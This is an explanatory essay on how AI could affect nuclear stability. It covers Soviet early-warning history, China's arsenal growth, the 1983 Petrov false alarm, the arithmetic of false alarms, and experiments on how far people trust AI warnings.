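By the early 1980s, Soviet leaders were openly afraid of a surprise attack. They reportedly considered a system that would launch missiles automatically if it lost contact with the leadership. They rejected it in favor of Perimeter, which left the final decision to surviving officers.

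Soviet intelligence also used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz explain in *Out of the Loop* (2025) that Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their view of the United States as aggressive. Its biased results contributed to a scare in November 1983, when Moscow raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

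The absence of nuclear war is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the risk had been 2% a year, the chance of 40 years without a war would still have been about 45%.

### Why is China building more nuclear weapons?

The US Defense Department estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024, and it expects more than 1,000 by 2030. China has added mobile missiles and the silo fields that analysts discovered in 2021. Its submarines now carry missiles that can reach parts of the United States from waters near China, much as Soviet Delta-class submarines could from waters near the Soviet Union. The department says China is preparing some of its missiles to launch on warning of an attack.

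Wu's research offers one explanation. If China has long relied on attackers being unsure they could destroy all of its weapons, it has more to fear from better surveillance than a country that expects hundreds of its warheads to survive an attack.

Some evidence suggests that China sees the danger this way. In 2018, Geist and Lohn wrote that Russia and China both appeared to believe that the United States was trying to use AI to threaten their nuclear forces. The United States may want to track mobile missiles to deal with a small nuclear power, but Russia and China worry that the same technology could later be used against them.

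Status may matter too. Chinese leaders want a world-class military by mid-century, and they may think a great power should have a large nuclear arsenal. Long and Green predicted that if China behaved like earlier rising powers, it would not accept decisive nuclear inferiority forever.

A third explanation is that China wants more bargaining power. A larger arsenal might make the United States more reluctant to intervene in a war over Taiwan, and would give China more to trade if it ever joined arms control talks.

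The silos are the hardest part of the build-up to explain, because a government that feared satellites would seem more likely to build mobile missiles than hundreds of fixed targets in the desert. But silos absorb an attacker's warheads, leaving fewer to use against mobile missiles. They also suit launch on warning, because their missiles only have to survive until the launch order arrives.

Fear that its forces wouldn't survive an attack therefore fits much of what China has built, but it doesn't explain why China needs so many weapons. Status and bargaining better explain the size of the build-up, though all three motives could have contributed. AI is unlikely to have started the build-up, because China was already digging the silos before the recent rapid progress in AI. US missile defenses and accurate conventional weapons had given Beijing reason to worry long before that.

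US limits on missile defense might help slow the build-up if China mainly fears for its deterrent, but they would probably make little difference if it mainly wants status.

### Do secure states take fewer risks with AI?

Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident states are in their second-strike forces, the fewer risks they will take with AI in their nuclear systems. The United States trusts its submarines, so it gains little by letting software decide whether an attack has begun. North Korea or Pakistan might accept a less reliable system if its leaders feared losing their weapons before they could retaliate.

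Horowitz also expects trust in AI to change over time. At first, people may trust it more than they should. In 2003, for example, US Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft after relying on a system that had misidentified them. After such failures, people may trust the technology too little even as it improves. With experience, their expectations should come to match what it can do.

Horowitz thinks trusting software too much is the greatest danger to stability. But trusting it too little is also dangerous, because an officer might ignore software that had correctly recognized a false alarm. Slightly too much suspicion may still be better than believing every report of a missile attack.

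This is still a theory, and Horowitz acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet on how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI a lower priority than intelligence analysis and planning. That fits Horowitz's prediction for a secure state, but the Pentagon may simply have had more urgent uses for AI.

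A state can also have a survivable force and still lack confidence in it. Russia has one of the two largest arsenals, yet it has been developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone, which Geist and Lohn attribute partly to fears about American counterforce. They also think Russia moved back toward large silo-based missiles partly because it worried about its mobile ones, even though it would have to fire the silo-based missiles during an attack to avoid losing them.

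If Horowitz is right, AI surveillance could do further harm by tempting states to automate retaliation, and the states it makes most anxious about their weapons would be the most tempted.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation would make a nuclear threat more convincing. They asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO struck its forces. Respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and the risk of an accident about 13 points higher, if an AI system would launch automatically than if President Vladimir Putin would decide.

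In a follow-up survey, 117 members of the British Parliament thought nuclear use was about equally likely in both cases, but they were about 9 points less willing to defy the automated threat. This suggests that a government might gain some bargaining power from automation, though much less than it would lose if the system made a mistake.

Bracken (2026) is more pessimistic than Horowitz. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, he expects the next 15 years to be intrinsically more dangerous, partly because AI can now help track mobile weapons. He compares this to car insurers learning customers' habits from a phone app, although customers install the app to get a discount and a missile crew can leave its phones behind. Bracken also expects rivals to copy or counter each advance, so no advantage would last long.

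Daryl Kimball warns in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that AI will leave commanders less time to think and may offer them lists of responses that omit more creative ways out of a crisis. Kimball recommends abandoning plans for prompt retaliation. Doing so would address the danger more directly than a promise to keep humans in control, because a person with five minutes to decide may accept whatever the software recommends.

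### The false alarm of 1983

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, the system gave the alert its highest confidence level. Satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for a missile launch. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction instead of an attack.

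Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains that Petrov doubted the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he knew the system was new and relatively untested. Neither reason came from the satellite data, so an AI system trained to recognize missile launches might have missed both.

AI could also prevent such alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to determine whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that from known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor.

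The more likely leaders thought an attack was before an alarm, the more seriously they should take it. The table shows the chance that an alarm is genuine, assuming the system detects every real attack.

| Chance of an attack that day, before the alarm | One false alarm every 1,000 days | One false alarm every 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% |

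Leaders who believe a rival can find all their weapons may think an attack is more likely, and they may be convinced by an alarm they would have dismissed in calmer times.

Better software produces fewer false alarms, but leaders are more likely to believe each one. If they would launch in response to 1% of false alarms under the old system but 10% under the better one, a tenfold drop in false alarms would leave the risk of an accidental launch unchanged.

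Launch on warning makes the decision harder. Leaders may have only minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and waiting may cost them their missiles. In a simple model, they should launch only if the chance that the attack is real is greater than:

p = C / (B + C)

Leaders who are warned of an attack must weigh the harm from launching by mistake against what they would lose by waiting if the attack were real. If they consider the two equally bad, they should launch when they are more than 50% sure the attack is real. If most of their force would survive, so that waiting would be only a tenth as bad as a mistaken launch, they should wait until they are about 91% sure. A survivable force therefore gives leaders a good reason to wait for more evidence.

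A false alarm about dispersal could also lead to war. Suppose American software mistakes a routine Chinese exercise for a rush to move launchers out of their garrisons. The United States puts more submarines to sea and readies its bombers. Chinese leaders see these preparations, fear a first strike and disperse their launchers for real. The software now appears to have been right, and the United States has a few hours in which it might still hit the launchers near their bases.

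If China relied on launch on warning, its leaders would also be watching for signs of incoming missiles during this crisis, so a second false alarm could be much more dangerous than the first.

### Experiments on AI warnings

Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. They read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, and in each had less than two minutes to decide whether to launch a preemptive strike. Everyone saw the same 25 warning signs. Some also saw a risk assessment that they believed an AI had produced.

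In the last crisis, the warning signs looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI estimated a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a strike. The numbers of people in the table are calculated from the percentages Tao reports.

| What people had seen before the last crisis | People who launched | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 3 of 34 | 8.8% |
| AI advice that had seemed reliable | 11 of 35 | 31.4% |
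| AI advice that had been badly wrong once | 4 of 44 | 9.1% |

Seeing the AI fail once seems to have made people think for themselves again, so showing officers such a failure could be an inexpensive way to train them. But the result depends on a few people, most of whom had no relevant expertise. Nobody received the same advice from a human, so it is possible that some would have followed any confident adviser. Officers who had relied on a system for years might trust it more than these participants did after four crises, but they might also be more careful when millions of lives really depended on them.

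Military training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 young members of the public from nine countries. Each person decided whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

The cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was supposedly well tested and 4.6% when it was still in training. The public hardly distinguished between the two, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated.

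However, the cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. The public did about as well as they would have by guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. They also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI.

The options presented to a leader can affect the decision as much as the warning does. Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt used virtual reality to put people through a simulated nuclear crisis. According to a summary from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the results cast doubt on whether a US president would decide as rationally as nuclear plans assume.

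Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* reports that in nuclear decision experiments, many people choose not to launch when their list of options includes not launching, but most choose some form of retaliation when it doesn't. An AI system that drew up the list could therefore influence the decision without recommending anything.

War games offer some evidence of how people behave when they think they have an advantage. Schwartz and Horowitz describe games in which military officers, officials and academics could exploit a weakness in a rival's nuclear command network. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. Most did not, but that risk would still worry a government facing such a rival.

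### When monitoring reassures

Monitoring has reassured states most when it showed that a rival was doing less than they feared. Photographs from U-2 spy planes ended American fears of a bomber gap, and those from CORONA satellites ended fears of a missile gap. During the Cuban missile crisis, satellite images showed that Soviet strategic forces were at low readiness, which was evidence that Moscow was not about to attack. In January 2025, years after inspections had stopped, the United States could still report that Russia had made no large breach of New START's limits.

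A state under observation gets much less reassurance than the state watching it. In 1962, Washington could tell from the low readiness of Soviet forces that they were unlikely to attack, but also that they would be slow to respond if attacked. A state that fears exposure may therefore keep its forces on higher alert, which makes it harder for its rival to tell caution from preparations for war.

Governments can reduce this danger by announcing exercises before they move launchers, so that analysts and software don't mistake the exercises for a real dispersal. Horowitz also suggests an agreement to share information about autonomous military systems, modeled on a US-Soviet agreement about incidents at sea. In November 2024, the United States and China publicly agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Satellite images can't be used to verify this, because a launcher looks the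 same whether a person or a computer gives the order to fire.
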